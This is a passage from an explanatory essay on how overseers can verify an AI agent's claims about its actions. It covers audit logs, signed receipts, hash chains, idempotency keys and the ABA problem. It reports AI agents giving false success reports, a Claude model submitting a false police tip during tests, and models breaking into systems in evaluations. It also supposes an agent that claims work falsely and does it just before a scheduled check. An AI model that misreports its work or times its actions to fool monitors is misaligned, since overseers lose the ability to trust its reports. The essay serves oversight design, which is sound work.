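Systems outside the store may have no such history. A courier's website might show only the current status, "delivered", and not yesterday's. The shop can copy the status into its own bitemporal table, but the transaction time is then when the shop learned of it, and the valid time is whatever the courier stated. If the courier gives no time and the shop checks the site every hour, the shop knows only that the status changed between two checks. It would miss any status that started and ended between checks.

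### Storage and deletion

A plain table would store order 4471 in one row instead of six. Each ordinary change closes one row and adds two, and a correction that covers exactly one row's period adds one. An order with n ordinary changes and c such corrections therefore has 1 + 2n + c rows. Order 4471 had two changes and one correction, which gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

Disk space is seldom the main obstacle. Quipu used about 8.3 kilobytes per batch of facts, a figure that held steady from 1,000 to 20,000 batches. At 100,000 batches a day, that would be roughly 300 gigabytes a year. Searching the history was a bigger problem because the time for some queries grew with the square of the store's size. One query that linked two kinds of fact took 133 seconds. A prototype that held the facts in memory cut this to 0.15 milliseconds.

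The duty to delete is harder to reconcile with keeping everything. A delivery address is personal data, and European data-protection law lets people demand that a company erase such data, with exceptions that include records the company must keep by law. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, the "delete" operation closes both periods but leaves the data in place. If an agent uses it and reports "I have deleted your medical notes", the notes are gone from the current records but remain in the database, so an overseer who queries only current records would wrongly accept the claim.

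A common compromise is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. Afterward, the overseer can still see that somebody wrote an address to order 4471 at 10:00:20, but can't confirm that the address was "12 Mill Lane". A shop that adopts this should check its agents' claims before it destroys the keys.

Even a table that keeps its full history holds only the writes that the database accepted. On the morning the agent's write failed, no row begins at 10:00:20. The table would look the same if the database had rejected the agent's request, if the request had been lost on the way, or if the agent had sent nothing. Brown had a similar problem with Quipu, which at first recorded refusals but not whose writes it had refused. Brown then changed the software to save the writer's identity with each verdict as it was made, because the identity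 could not be recovered later from a write that had been undone.

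## Evidence recorded at the moment of action: logs and receipts

The shop can also record each step of an agent's request, including those before the database accepts anything. A receipt is a record made at the moment of an action, stating what was requested, decided or changed. On the morning the write to order 4471 failed, receipts would have shown how far the request got.

### Requested, permitted, accepted, changed

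Suppose the shop places a gateway between its agent and its order system. A gateway is a program that checks every request against the shop's rules and forwards the ones it allows. The request to change the address passes through four steps, and each step can succeed even if the next does not.

| What happened | Why the next step might not follow |
|---|---|
| The agent requested "12 Mill Lane" | The gateway refuses because the parcel is already packed |
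| The gateway permitted the change | The order system rejects it because the customer has edited the order since the agent read it |
| The order system accepted the change and put it in a queue | The program that works through the queue crashes before it reaches order 4471 |
| The stored address changed | (This is the last step) |

The reply "accepted" shows only that the third step happened, but an agent that receives it will probably report "I changed the address", which is a claim about the fourth step. A record of a later step also doesn't prove that the earlier ones happened. For example, the stored address changed to "12 Mill Lane" on the morning the clerk corrected the order, although the agent's request had failed.

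The records therefore need something that ties them to one request. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for this. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Each record states whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft requires two records for any change to an outside system, one for the permission and one for the result. The second should include the first one's identifier.

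An overseer who uses this format has to read the outcome field together with the field that shows whether the record was written before or after the action. An outcome of "success" means that the action worked as intended if the record was written afterward, but only that the gateway allowed it if the record was written beforehand. A program that counted every "success" as a completed change would include changes that the gateway allowed but the order system later rejected.

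The draft also requires the recorder to log a refusal before the action could have run. If the gateway writes "denied" only afterwards, the entry is no evidence that it stopped anything. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) similarly labels each approval by how much control the approver had. "Observe only" means that the evidence arrived after the action had run or the agent had given up, so the approval doesn't count as a check that could have prevented the action. Wang's format also has a separate record of what the agent assumed when it decided, which would help in cases like the bank fee, where the overseer needed the balances the agent had read.

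### How a hash-chained log works

These records are useful only if nobody has edited them since. A hash-chained log makes edits detectable by means of a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. For order 4471, the log would grow like this:

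1. The recorder writes entry 1, "agent requests 12 Mill Lane".
2. It computes the hash of entry 1.
3. It writes entry 2, "gateway permits the change", and includes the hash of entry 1.
4. It writes entry 3, "stored address changed", and includes the hash of entry 2.

In Sharif's draft, each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. The software puts the previous record into a standard layout before hashing it, so differences in spacing don't change the hash. To check the log, the overseer recomputes each record's hash and compares it with the one stored in the next record.

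If somebody changes "Lane" to "Road" in entry 1, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 2. The forger can correct entry 2, but that changes its own hash, so entry 3 needs correcting too, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can do all this in a moment. Giving a recent hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, protects against this because the rewritten log will no longer produce that hash.

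Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still consistent. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, showed this with a log of 600 entries and an outside copy of the hash at entry 400. The outside copy exposed the deletion when Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, but not when Zhou cut it to 550, which still included entry 400. Sending out a hash every hour therefore leaves up to an hour of entries unprotected, or longer if a hash fails to send.

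Lawful deletion also weakens the chain. When someone has a right to have a record erased, Sharif's draft replaces its content with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so the checker can accept that the content no longer matches the hash. The overseer can still see that a record existed and when, but not what it contained. Anyone allowed to create tombstones can hide an inconvenient entry the same way.

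### What a signature adds

A chain shows that the entries fit together but not who wrote them, so the gateway can also sign each receipt. It computes the receipt's hash, combines it with a private key that only the gateway holds, and attaches the result. The overseer checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the receipt or signed it with another key. Zhou points out that the overseer must obtain the public key separately from the receipt, since a forger could attach their own key.

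A signed receipt can still be false. If a write fails but a faulty program reports success to the gateway, the gateway will sign a false receipt and every check will pass. He and Yu (2026) observe in *Beyond Memory* that a system may also sign too early, issuing a receipt for a database transaction that then aborts. They set out four levels of evidence for a receipt, from a valid format and signature up to proof that the receipt and its outcome are in the system's durable records. Only the highest level shows that the transaction committed.

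Zhou found two further gaps by testing working software that issues receipts for actions by Claude Code and Codex. Each receipt repeats some details from the log entry it refers to. Zhou created five validly signed receipts that contradicted their supporting evidence, and the software accepted all five until Zhou added the missing comparisons.

More careful checking can't close the other gap, because the part of the software that handles Codex joined the pieces of a command with spaces before computing the hash. A command to delete one file called "old orders" would then produce the same record as a command to delete two files called "old" and "orders". The receipt would be authentic, but the overseer couldn't tell from it which files the agent had asked to delete.

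### Who should keep the record

Sharif's draft lets an agent record its own actions only where little trust is at stake, because the agent could leave out or alter entries unnoticed. Where the requirements are higher, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key. This could be a gateway, a program that runs alongside the agent, or an outside monitoring system.

The argument holds even if the agent is honest. On the morning of the failed write, the agent believed the address had changed, so a log it wrote itself would have repeated the mistake. A recorder between the harness and the database would have logged the request going out and no confirmation coming back.

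Sharif also argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit anything. That may be true of the recording program, but the company that runs the agent often runs the gateway too, and it may not want its customers to learn about a failure. A record held by a third party would be stronger evidence in a dispute between the shop and a customer.

Even an accurate log omits changes that bypass the system recording them. If the agent has its own credentials for the order database, it can change an address without going through the gateway, and the log will show no gap. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) addresses this by giving only one component the credentials to change anything, so the agent can propose a change but can't carry it out. The paper's proof that the records can be trusted still assumes that every change has a record, and it includes a term for the probability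 that this assumption fails. That probability depends on how well the company manages its credentials.

A 2026 case involved records held by two organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a sensitive form that Claude submitted on a real website when it should not have. It does not name the site's owner, but the Philadelphia police described the incident in a statement. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On the department's page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" in the area. According to the police, this happened on 18 July, and Anthropic told them it had discovered the tip on 28 September.

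Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police first learned of it when the company contacted them on 7 October. They then found the submission in the website's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

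Establishing what happened required both sets of records. The tip reads like a message from a witness, so the website's copy alone would not have led anyone to an AI company. Anthropic could see from its logs what the model had submitted, but it needed the police's help to find out what happened to the tip afterward. The records had existed for 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip.

Searching such records takes a lot of work and can still miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for a different problem, models that had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, the company identified a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts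 and found no others as severe.

### Judging an action by the rules of its time

Whether the agent had permission to send the police tip depends on its exact instructions. ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions prohibited submitting "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms. If someone had later added a ban on submitting forms, an overseer reading the new version would have concluded that the agent broke an explicit rule. Two designs from 2026 avoid this mistake, one by setting the time at which permission counts and the other by locking the text of the rules.

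Rhodes and Kang require a contract for every job, stating what the agent may do and when. A separate log lists revoked contracts. They define a contract C as fresh at time t if that log contains no valid revocation of C before t, and they take t from the recorder's clock, not the agent's. Suppose a manager issues a contract that lets the agent edit addresses from 09:00 to 17:00, but revokes it at 11:00. The contract was fresh at 10:00:20, when the agent changed order 4471, so that change remains authorised however late the overseer checks. A change at 11:30 would be unauthorised, even if the agent had started the job at 10:00.

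The later revocation may still matter to whoever relies on the work. Rhodes and Kang issue a certificate for each valid job and give the certificate its own status, which can be active, suspended or revoked. If the manager revoked the permission because the agent had been misreading addresses, the shop could suspend the certificate and hold the parcel while still acknowledging that the agent had permission when it acted.

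The validator checks five conditions: the job started with a valid authorisation, a permission covers every change, nothing changed after a refusal, the chain of records is intact, and the recorded inputs match those declared for the job. An early prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal job, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

In Zhou's design, the software loads the policy before the agent acts, decides whether the policy allows the action, and saves the decision with hashes of the policy text and the action. The action can proceed only after this entry is saved. A receipt issued later copies the hashes from the entry and never recomputes them from the current policy file.

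The $40 refund was approved at 10:05, when the limit was $50, and the manager cut the limit to $30 at 11:00. If the software computed the policy's hash when it issued the receipt at noon, the receipt would pair an approved $40 refund with a policy that forbids it. With the copied hash of the 10:05 policy, the overseer finds that the current file doesn't match and knows that the rules have changed since. The hash can't be turned back into the old rules, so the shop must also keep every version of the policy. Brown's database, which stores the history of its rules, would supply the old text.

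Neither design proves that the policy was sensible. Zhou's receipts record a decision made before the action, so they don't prove that the action ran, and the overseer still needs a record of the result. The checks took a median of about 85 milliseconds per action on Zhou's computer, which is slower than Rhodes and Kang's prototype but negligible compared with the seconds a model spends on reasoning.

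### When the records support no verdict

An overseer with a stack of signed receipts may still not have what a particular claim requires. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give an exact test for this. Let τ be everything that happened in a run, c(τ) the truth of the claim, and φ(τ) the evidence somebody kept. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for any two possible runs τ₁ and τ₂,

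φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Evidence settles a claim only if the claim is true in every run that could have left that evidence, or false in every one. The noon reading of order 4471 doesn't settle whether the agent changed the address, because it would show "12 Mill Lane" whether the agent's write succeeded or the clerk entered the address. A receipt from the order system that identifies the agent's request and confirms the change was committed would show which happened.

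Zhu and Chang built a verifier that marks each claim as pass, invalid or inconclusive. They applied it to 1,392 historical records from six sets of simulated sales between buyers and sellers, some of which involved language models. Each record keeps the offers, the buyer's choice, the private values used to score the deal, and the software versions. The private values are easy to guess, so someone could recover one from a plain hash by hashing every likely number until one matched. The design prevents this by mixing a secret random number into each hash.

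For the 600 records from scripted sellers, the verifier re-ran each sale from the start and got exactly the recorded result. For the other 792, it started from the recorded offer, because a language model might produce a different one if run again, and those results also matched. The verifier's verdicts also matched all five from an earlier manual audit, although five is too few to say much about its accuracy.

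The overseer returned "invalid" when the evidence showed that a comparison was unsound, as in one experiment where the two groups had used different formats for their offers. It returned "inconclusive" when the evidence was missing or too weak. In another experiment, the estimated effect of a safeguard was +37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3. An overseer that could only answer true or false would have had to guess.

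The researchers also asked which kinds of record could settle the twelve claims their format covers. Neither a generic signed receipt nor a transcript with the final result settled any of them. A receipt for a single sale, with its private evidence opened, settled six. The full format settled all twelve, as expected, since they designed it for those claims. The generic receipt's failure is the more useful result for a shop, because it means that signing existing software logs may not help with the claims its overseers care about.

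Missing records need a different remedy, which is to list the planned work in advance. In a further test, Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned runs before any of them began. When they withheld the final receipt for one run, the verifier reported that it couldn't confirm the set was complete. When they withheld the private evidence instead, it confirmed that all 30 runs were present but returned "inconclusive" on the claims about money. A shop could list each job before giving it to an agent, then check for jobs without receipts. The list wouldn't expose an extra action that nobody planned and no recorder captured.

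### When the reply is lost

Sometimes the agent can't know what happened. Suppose it asks the shop's payment system to refund $40 on order 4471. The refund goes through, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The harness logs "timeout", which is accurate but would be equally accurate if the request had never arrived.

If a refund goes through but the agent receives no confirmation, an agent that reports "the refund failed" is wrong, and one that tries again may pay the customer twice, for a total of $80. Entering a new address of "12 Mill Lane" twice gives the same result as entering it once, unless the customer has switched to "9 High Street" in between, in which case the second attempt overwrites the newer address. A version token would prevent this by making the system refuse a write if the order has changed since the agent read it. But if the agent's own first write raised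 the version, the system also refuses the retry, and the agent may wrongly conclude that somebody else edited the order.

Programmers solve this with an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action:

1. Before its first attempt, the harness creates a key, such as "refund-4471-a", and saves it.
2. It sends the refund request with the key attached.
3. The payment system makes the refund and stores the key with the result, in a single transaction.
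4. The reply gets lost.
5. The harness asks what happened to "refund-4471-a", and the payment system returns the stored result.

If the system offers no way to check whether a request went through, the harness can send the whole request again with the same key. The payment system recognises the key and returns the first result without paying again. The harness has to reuse the saved key for this to work, because the system could pay twice if each attempt has a new key. A second, genuine refund needs its own key, or the system will treat it as a repeat of the first and not pay it.

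The overseer can also use the key. The claim "Refund-4471-a succeeded at 10:05" refers to a numbered event, so the overseer can confirm it in the payment system's record long after the fraud team has reversed the refund. The overseer should look up the key rather than resend the request, because resending would trigger the refund if the first request had never arrived.

An answer of "no such key" is harder to interpret. The request may still be waiting in a queue, in which case the refund will happen after the overseer has concluded that it didn't. Or the refund may have gone through and the payment system may have since deleted the key, in which case a retry would pay the customer a second time. A design by He and Yu for storing an agent's data avoids the second problem. Each proposed change has an identifier with one permanent outcome, so if a reply is lost, the agent can use the identifier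 to look up the outcome. When the system clears out old records, it keeps a cut-off point and refuses any identifier from before it. A computer search through 2,808,230 possible states of a simplified model found no violation of the design's rules, which is good evidence for the design but doesn't test any particular company's software.

These guarantees cover only the system that stores the key. He and Yu note that no local method can tie an irreversible action to an unrelated remote system so that both succeed or both fail. If a courier's website accepts no keys and shows no history, the agent may have no safe way to find out whether its booking went through. It can still truthfully report that it sent the request at 10:05 and received no reply, and a checker can confirm this from the gateway's log.

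## What re-running the check later proves

Many overseers have no gateway log to consult, so they simply query the system again. If order 4471 shows "12 Mill Lane" at noon, they conclude that the agent changed the address at ten, as it reported. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The query tests what the agent claimed.
2. The query reads the authoritative state.
3. Nothing relevant changed between the report and the check.
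4. Nobody else produced the result.

If any of these is wrong, the check can pass even though the claim was false.

### When the check passes but the claim was false

Queries often test a weaker claim than the one the agent made. An agent that reports "I emailed the customer" may only have saved a draft, and searching the mailbox for the customer's name would find a draft as well as a sent email. For this reason, the grading rules in *Verify by Doing* (2026) require an AI evaluator to distinguish a prepared draft from a delivered message.

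*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an agent that records an invoice. A check that the invoice's row exists will pass even if a fault left the amount blank, so the paper's check also compares the invoice number and the amount with what the agent sent. A check like this can easily leave something out. In another of the paper's tasks, the agent must activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, but the paper's formula for success covers only the account's status and activation date, so it would be satisfied even if the customer received two messages or none.

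The final state can't test a claim about how the agent worked. Advani cites an analysis in which Cao and colleagues found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in between 27% and 78% of the runs that *τ-bench* had counted as successes. The database was right at the end of those runs, but a claim like "I followed the refund policy" would have been false.

A copy can also agree with the report when the system of record does not. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a shop whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank statement each receive separate messages about a payment. Some messages arrive late, some twice, and some never. The ledger gets an entry as soon as the shop requests the money, long before anyone knows whether the payment will succeed. An overseer who reads the ledger would therefore accept "the customer has paid" for payments that later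 fail. One of the simple programs Sharma tested shipped the goods as soon as that entry appeared. Because most payments succeed, it made the right decision 65.7% of the time, the second-best score among programs without inside information. But on 66.0% of tasks it took an irreversible step before the payment had any outcome.

Sometimes the claim becomes true after the agent makes it. Suppose the order system queues the agent's address change at 10:00:20 and applies it at 10:20. The agent's report at 10:00:30 that it had changed the address was false, but the noon query returns the new address, "12 Mill Lane", without anyone else having touched the order. The delay is harmless if the parcel leaves in the evening, but if the warehouse printed the label at 10:10, the parcel is on its way to the old address.

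The last premise fails because the clerk typed "12 Mill Lane" at 10:40. Automatic graders can make the same mistake the overseer made that morning. In their database tests, Zheng and colleagues credit a valid final outcome even when the competing program produced it. That is reasonable for judging whether the system ended up in a safe state, but it can't show that the agent did the work.

The result may even have been there before the agent started. In some *τ-bench* tasks, the customer asks for a refund on a ticket that doesn't allow one, so the correct final database is the same as the original. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that such an agent passes 5 of 115 shop tasks.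 An overseer can check whether the result was already there by running the same query before the agent begins.

### The ABA problem

Suppose the overseer reads order 4471 at 10:05 and again at noon, and sees "12 Mill Lane" both times. It is tempting to conclude that the address stayed the same in between, but here is a morning on which it didn't:

| Time | Event | Address |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:20 | Agent's write takes effect | 12 Mill Lane |
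| 10:05 | Overseer's first check | 12 Mill Lane |
| 10:40 | Customer changes the address | 9 High Street |
| 11:00 | Warehouse prints the label | 9 High Street |
| 11:15 | Customer changes it back | 12 Mill Lane |
| 12:00 | Overseer's second check | 12 Mill Lane |

Both checks passed, but the parcel went to 9 High Street. If the agent had reported "the order ships to 12 Mill Lane", that claim turned out to be false, and rereading the address later would not reveal this, however many times it was done.

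Programmers call this the ABA problem, because the value goes from A to B and back to A. It can also hide real work. If the agent changes the address and somebody restores the old one, an overseer who compares the order before and after will think the agent did nothing.

The problem is well known in programs that share memory. SEI's *CON09-C. Avoid the ABA problem when using lock-free algorithms*, one of a set of rules for safe programming, gives an example with a queue that holds items A, B and C. One program prepares to remove A and records that B comes next. Before it removes A, another program removes A and B and then puts A back. The first program correctly confirms that A is at the front, then makes B the new front. But B is no longer in the queue, and the memory that held it may now contain something else, so the program can crash.

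The first program's check was a kind of conditional write that depended on the value rather than a version. *On the Time and Space Complexity of ABA Prevention and Detection* (Aghazadeh and Woelfel, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which IBM introduced. Each write also changes a tag, and the program compares tags instead of values. The version tokens described earlier work this way. In the table above, the order might be at version 18 at 10:05 and version 20 at noon. The overseer would then know that the order had changed twice, but not what the address had been in between.

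Tags work only if they never repeat. A two-digit counter that reads 17 will read 17 again after a hundred writes, so a check made right after the hundredth will miss all of them. Aghazadeh and Woelfel prove that if n processes share simple storage cells of limited size, they need at least n − 1 cells to detect every write to a single bit. One cell is enough if it can hold a counter that grows without limit. A shop's database is much closer to having an unlimited counter, since a 64-bit counter that rises a million times a second takes more than 500,000 years to repeat.

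### When the check fails but the claim was true

To conclude from a mismatch that the agent's claim was false, an overseer also needs a query that tests the claim, a reading of the authoritative state and no relevant change since the report. The remaining condition is that nobody has undone the result, rather than that nobody else produced it.

The query may be too strict. If the order system shortens "12 Mill Lane" to "12 Mill Ln" when it saves an address, a program that compares the two letter by letter will reject a true report. Or the overseer's account may lack permission to see the order, in which case the query returns nothing. *Verify by Doing* has a rule that "missing end-state access is not proof of failure".

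The overseer may also be reading a copy that lags behind, and waiting doesn't always help. In one of Sharma's cases, a payment goes through 290 seconds after the shop requests it, but the message about it never reaches the processor's status page. A check of that page will fail no matter how many times the overseer runs it, but the bank statement shows the money a minute after the payment goes through.

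Sometimes the standard changes but the record doesn't, as when the manager lowered the refund limit. A check can fail because of such a change in USC Viterbi's *auditable*, an open-source tool that repeats an agent's past decisions using current data. In its main example, the tool reverses a $2,083.20 payment because the budget had fallen below that amount six days after the agent approved the payment.

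Somebody may also have undone the result, as the customer did by entering "9 High Street" at 10:40. This is probably the most common of the four possibilities in a busy shop, because it can happen whenever a customer changes their mind, without anyone making a mistake.

Some checks have no correct answer yet. Sharma built 45 pairs of tasks in which the shop's four systems show the same data for both tasks at the moment of decision, but one payment will later succeed and the other will fail. The agent can also query an authoritative source, but it returns "unknown" for both tasks until the payment has an outcome. Until then, the agent can't tell the two tasks apart from the available data. An overseer who has to choose between "true" and "false" can only guess, so Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allow their checks a third result, "unknown".

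Even a correct verdict of "false" doesn't settle whether the agent is to blame. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which places agents in simulated offices, sets five conditions for counting a failed check against the agent: the agent could have known what people expected of it; it could have done it; the check fails the behaviour it should fail and passes the behaviour it should pass; the situation being checked arose in that run; and the saved record is enough to decide. The last two depend on what happened in the run, so they have to be confirmed each time. A shop could use the same conditions almost unchanged. For instance, an agent that never received a customer's new address should not be marked down for using the old one.

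### How quickly a check loses its value

A later check still has some value despite these counterexamples, because most of them are uncommon over a short period. Its value depends on how quickly the record changes. The following model illustrates this with invented rates.

Other people and programs edit the record after the agent acts. Their edits turn a record that matches the agent's claim into a non-matching one at a rate of m per hour, and a non-matching record into a matching one at a rate of g per hour. At a rate of 0.10 per hour, the chance of such a change in any one minute is about 0.17%. The query makes no errors, so the check passes exactly when the record matches the claim at the time the query runs.

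Let x be the probability that the record matches after t hours. Matching records are lost at m and gained at g, so x changes at the rate

dx/dt = g(1 − x) − mx.

If nobody checks for a very long time, x settles at p = g/(g + m), whether or not the claim was true. The distance between x and p shrinks by the factor E = exp(−(g + m)t). The record starts at x = 1 if the claim was true and at x = 0 if it was false, which gives

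- probability of a pass if the claim was true: p + (1 − p)E
- probability of a pass if the claim was false: p(1 − E)

The difference between the two equals E. E is 1 at the time of the report, when the check perfectly separates true claims from false ones, and falls towards 0 over the following hours.

With m = 0.10 and g = 0.02, p is one sixth. If 80% of the agent's claims are true, then out of 1,000 claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. After one hour E is 0.887, so about 725 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones pass. A claim that passes therefore has about a 99.5% chance of being true. About 75 true claims and 196 false ones fail, so a claim that fails still has a 28% chance of having been true.

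| Hours after the claim | Passes if true | Passes if false | Chance it was true, after a pass | Chance it was true, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 1.9% | 99.5% | 28% |
| 2 | 82.2% | 3.6% | 98.9% | 42% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 8.6% | 96.4% | 65% |
| 24 | 21.3% | 15.7% | 84% | 79% |

After 24 hours, re-running the check provides almost no evidence about the claim. If the overseer was 80% confident in the claim before the check, a pass raises that to 84% and a failure lowers it to 79%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a pass is if the claim is true than if it is false, has fallen from 48 after one hour to less than 1.4.

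In this example, a pass stays informative for longer than a fail. At six hours, a pass still raises the overseer's belief in the agent's claim to 96%, while a fail only lowers it to 65%. Under the invented rates, a true result is lost five times as fast as one is gained by accident, so a true claim is more likely to fail the later check than a false claim is to pass it.

The two extreme cases are the most useful in practice. If nobody else could have produced the result, g is 0 and a false claim can never pass. A pass is then conclusive however late the check is run, but a fail becomes weaker evidence over time. With m still at 0.10, a fail after 24 hours leaves a 78% chance that the claim was true. An overseer can often make g 0 by having the agent include something that nobody else would type, such as a random reference number in the order's notes.

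If nobody can undo the result, as with the stable properties described earlier, m is 0. A fail is then conclusive at any delay, because a true claim would still pass, but a pass becomes weaker evidence as the delay grows. If the overseer starts out 80% confident in the claim and g is 0.02, a pass after 24 hours raises that to 91%, while a pass after a week raises it only to 81%.

What a failed check proves also depends on how likely the claim was to be true beforehand. In Advani's customer-service runs, about 93% of success claims were true, assuming as before that every successful run ended with a success claim. At the same rates, a claim that fails a check one hour later still has a 56% chance of having been true, so an overseer who blamed the agent for every such fail would be wrong more often than right. The better an agent's record, the more likely it is that someone else caused a late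 mismatch.

### Where the rates could come from

A shop can estimate m and g from past changes to its records. Search engines have a similar problem, because they keep copies of web pages and have to decide how often to fetch them again. Cho and Garcia-Molina treated the changes to a page as a Poisson process, which means the changes happen independently and at a constant average rate, as in the model above.

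They also worked out a correction for an error that would affect a shop as well. A program that looks at a page once an hour counts two changes in the same hour as one, so it thinks the page changes less often than it does. Grimes and O'Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, give the corrected formula for the average time between changes:

−1 / ln((T − X + 0.5) / (T + 0.5))

T is the number of hours and X is the number of hourly visits that found a change. Suppose a program visits for 100 hours and finds a change 60 times. Dividing 100 by 60 gives an average of 1.67 hours between changes, but the formula gives 1.10. A shop that used the same division on hourly copies of its orders table would also overestimate the time between changes, and so would overrate its late checks. A complete log of changes avoids the problem because nothing has to be guessed.

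Grimes and O'Brien, who worked at Google, tested the assumption that pages change at a constant rate by visiting 29,000 fast-changing pages every hour. Relatively few pages fitted it strictly, though they add that only a small portion differed from it significantly. Nearly 20% looked more like pages that update on the hour. Many others changed at intervals of exactly 24 hours. Changes were less common at night, and less common still at weekends.

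Shop records also change at regular times. If a program tidies the addresses at 02:00 every day, a check at 01:50 may be nearly as reliable as one at 18:00 the evening before, while a check at 02:10 may be much less reliable. The model assumes a smooth decline, so it would miss this sudden drop. It would also go wrong if one faulty import changed 500 orders at once. The 500 failed checks would all result from the same event, so they wouldn't give an overseer 500 separate reasons to distrust the agent.

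The assumption is least accurate when the agent can still act. If the agent knows that the overseer checks at noon, it can make a false claim at 10:00:30 and do the work at 11:59. The rate g is then close to zero for most of the morning and very high just before the check, so a pass shows only that the work was done by noon. An honest agent can produce the same result by noticing its mistake at 11:50 and fixing it, as it should. The overseer can handle both cases by looking up when the last write happened, or by removing the agent's write access once it has reported.

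### Running the check again

In the model above, an overseer who is unsure about a result gains nothing by repeating the check. What happens to the record after noon depends only on its state at noon, so once the overseer has an accurate noon reading, another at one o'clock adds no information about what was true at ten. *Information Aging through Queues* (2018) proves a related result for any process in which the future depends only on the present and the rules stay constant. The information that a reading carries about the state at another time never increases as the gap between the two times grows. An overseer who can keep only one reading should keep the earliest one after the claim.

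Repeating makes more sense when the check itself is unreliable. For example, the same software test can fail and then pass on the same code. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied 1,960 software projects that use GitHub's service for building and testing code automatically. Developers had re-run 52,610 builds, excluding those that had only been waiting for approval, and 67.73% of these contained a job that both failed and succeeded on the same code. The usual causes included unreliable tests and network faults. Developers mostly re-run a build when they suspect that the result is wrong, so the share among all builds would be much lower. The outcome changed only after more than one re-run in 10,406 of the builds, and some needed as many as 20.

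So an agent that reports "the tests pass" may have run them until they did. If a false claim passes by chance 5% of the time, the probability of at least one pass in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ,

which is 40% for ten tries. Suppose that a true claim passes 90% of the time and that 80% of claims are true. One pass on a single try raises the overseer's belief to almost 99%. If the overseer hears only that the check passed at some point in ten tries, the figure is 91%, because a false claim had ten chances.

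Re-running a check misleads an overseer when the failures are discarded. An overseer who sees all ten results can judge the claim much better than one who sees a single result, since a true claim would hardly ever pass only once in ten tries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each attempt its own identity and recording the state it started from, because the system may have changed between attempts. Without these records, a fail followed by a pass could mean either that the check is unreliable or that somebody fixed the problem in the meantime.

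Re-running a check is also a poor way to find rare faults. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies the same formula to a test that fails once in 10,000 runs. Running it 1,000 times gives less than a 10% chance of seeing it fail.

A related practice is to have the agent produce new answers until one passes the check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this can't make a passing answer less likely to be wrong. Tests that miss a certain kind of error will miss it on every attempt. On the programming problems they studied, the best number of attempts was often below ten once they penalized wrong answers that passed.

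The formula for ten tries assumes that the tries are independent, but repeated reads of one stale copy are not. If a cache still holds the old address, all ten reads return it, and the overseer learns no more than from one read. Sharma measured the effect of relying on copies by running every task five times, with different messages delayed or lost each time. A program that kept re-reading the processor's copy made the right decision in 54.0% of single runs, but it was right in all five runs on only 17.4% of tasks, because its success depended on which messages got through. Another program waited for a definite answer from the authoritative source before doing anything irreversible. It was right in 85.4% of single runs and in all five runs on the same 85.4% of tasks. The language models Sharma tested used the authoritative source in 99.6% of their runs, although nobody had told them to prefer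 it.

### Undoing the logged changes

A late check becomes strong evidence again if the overseer also has a complete log of what changed after the claim. The overseer can then work backwards from the present:

1. Read the current value.
2. Find the newest logged change to the record, and confirm that its new value is the value in hand.
3. Replace that value with the old value from the same log entry.
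4. Repeat with the next newest change, and stop on reaching the moment of the claim.

On both mornings, the noon query alone gives the wrong verdict, and undoing the later change in the log corrects it. On the first morning, the order shows "9 High Street" at noon. The log has one later change, at 10:40, when the customer replaced "12 Mill Lane" with that address. Undoing it gives "12 Mill Lane", so the agent's report was true. On the other morning, the order shows "12 Mill Lane" at noon, but the log shows that the clerk later changed it from the old address. Undoing that change gives the old address, so the agent's report was false.

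This requires a log of the changes made after the moment in question, including the old values. An entry such as "address set to 9 High Street" can't be undone, because it doesn't include the previous address. The log doesn't have to cover the agent's own action, and there is no need for a snapshot from ten o'clock or a database that keeps old versions. The test database built by Zheng and colleagues has a suitable log, in which a trigger saves the old row, the new row and the writer's identity for every write.

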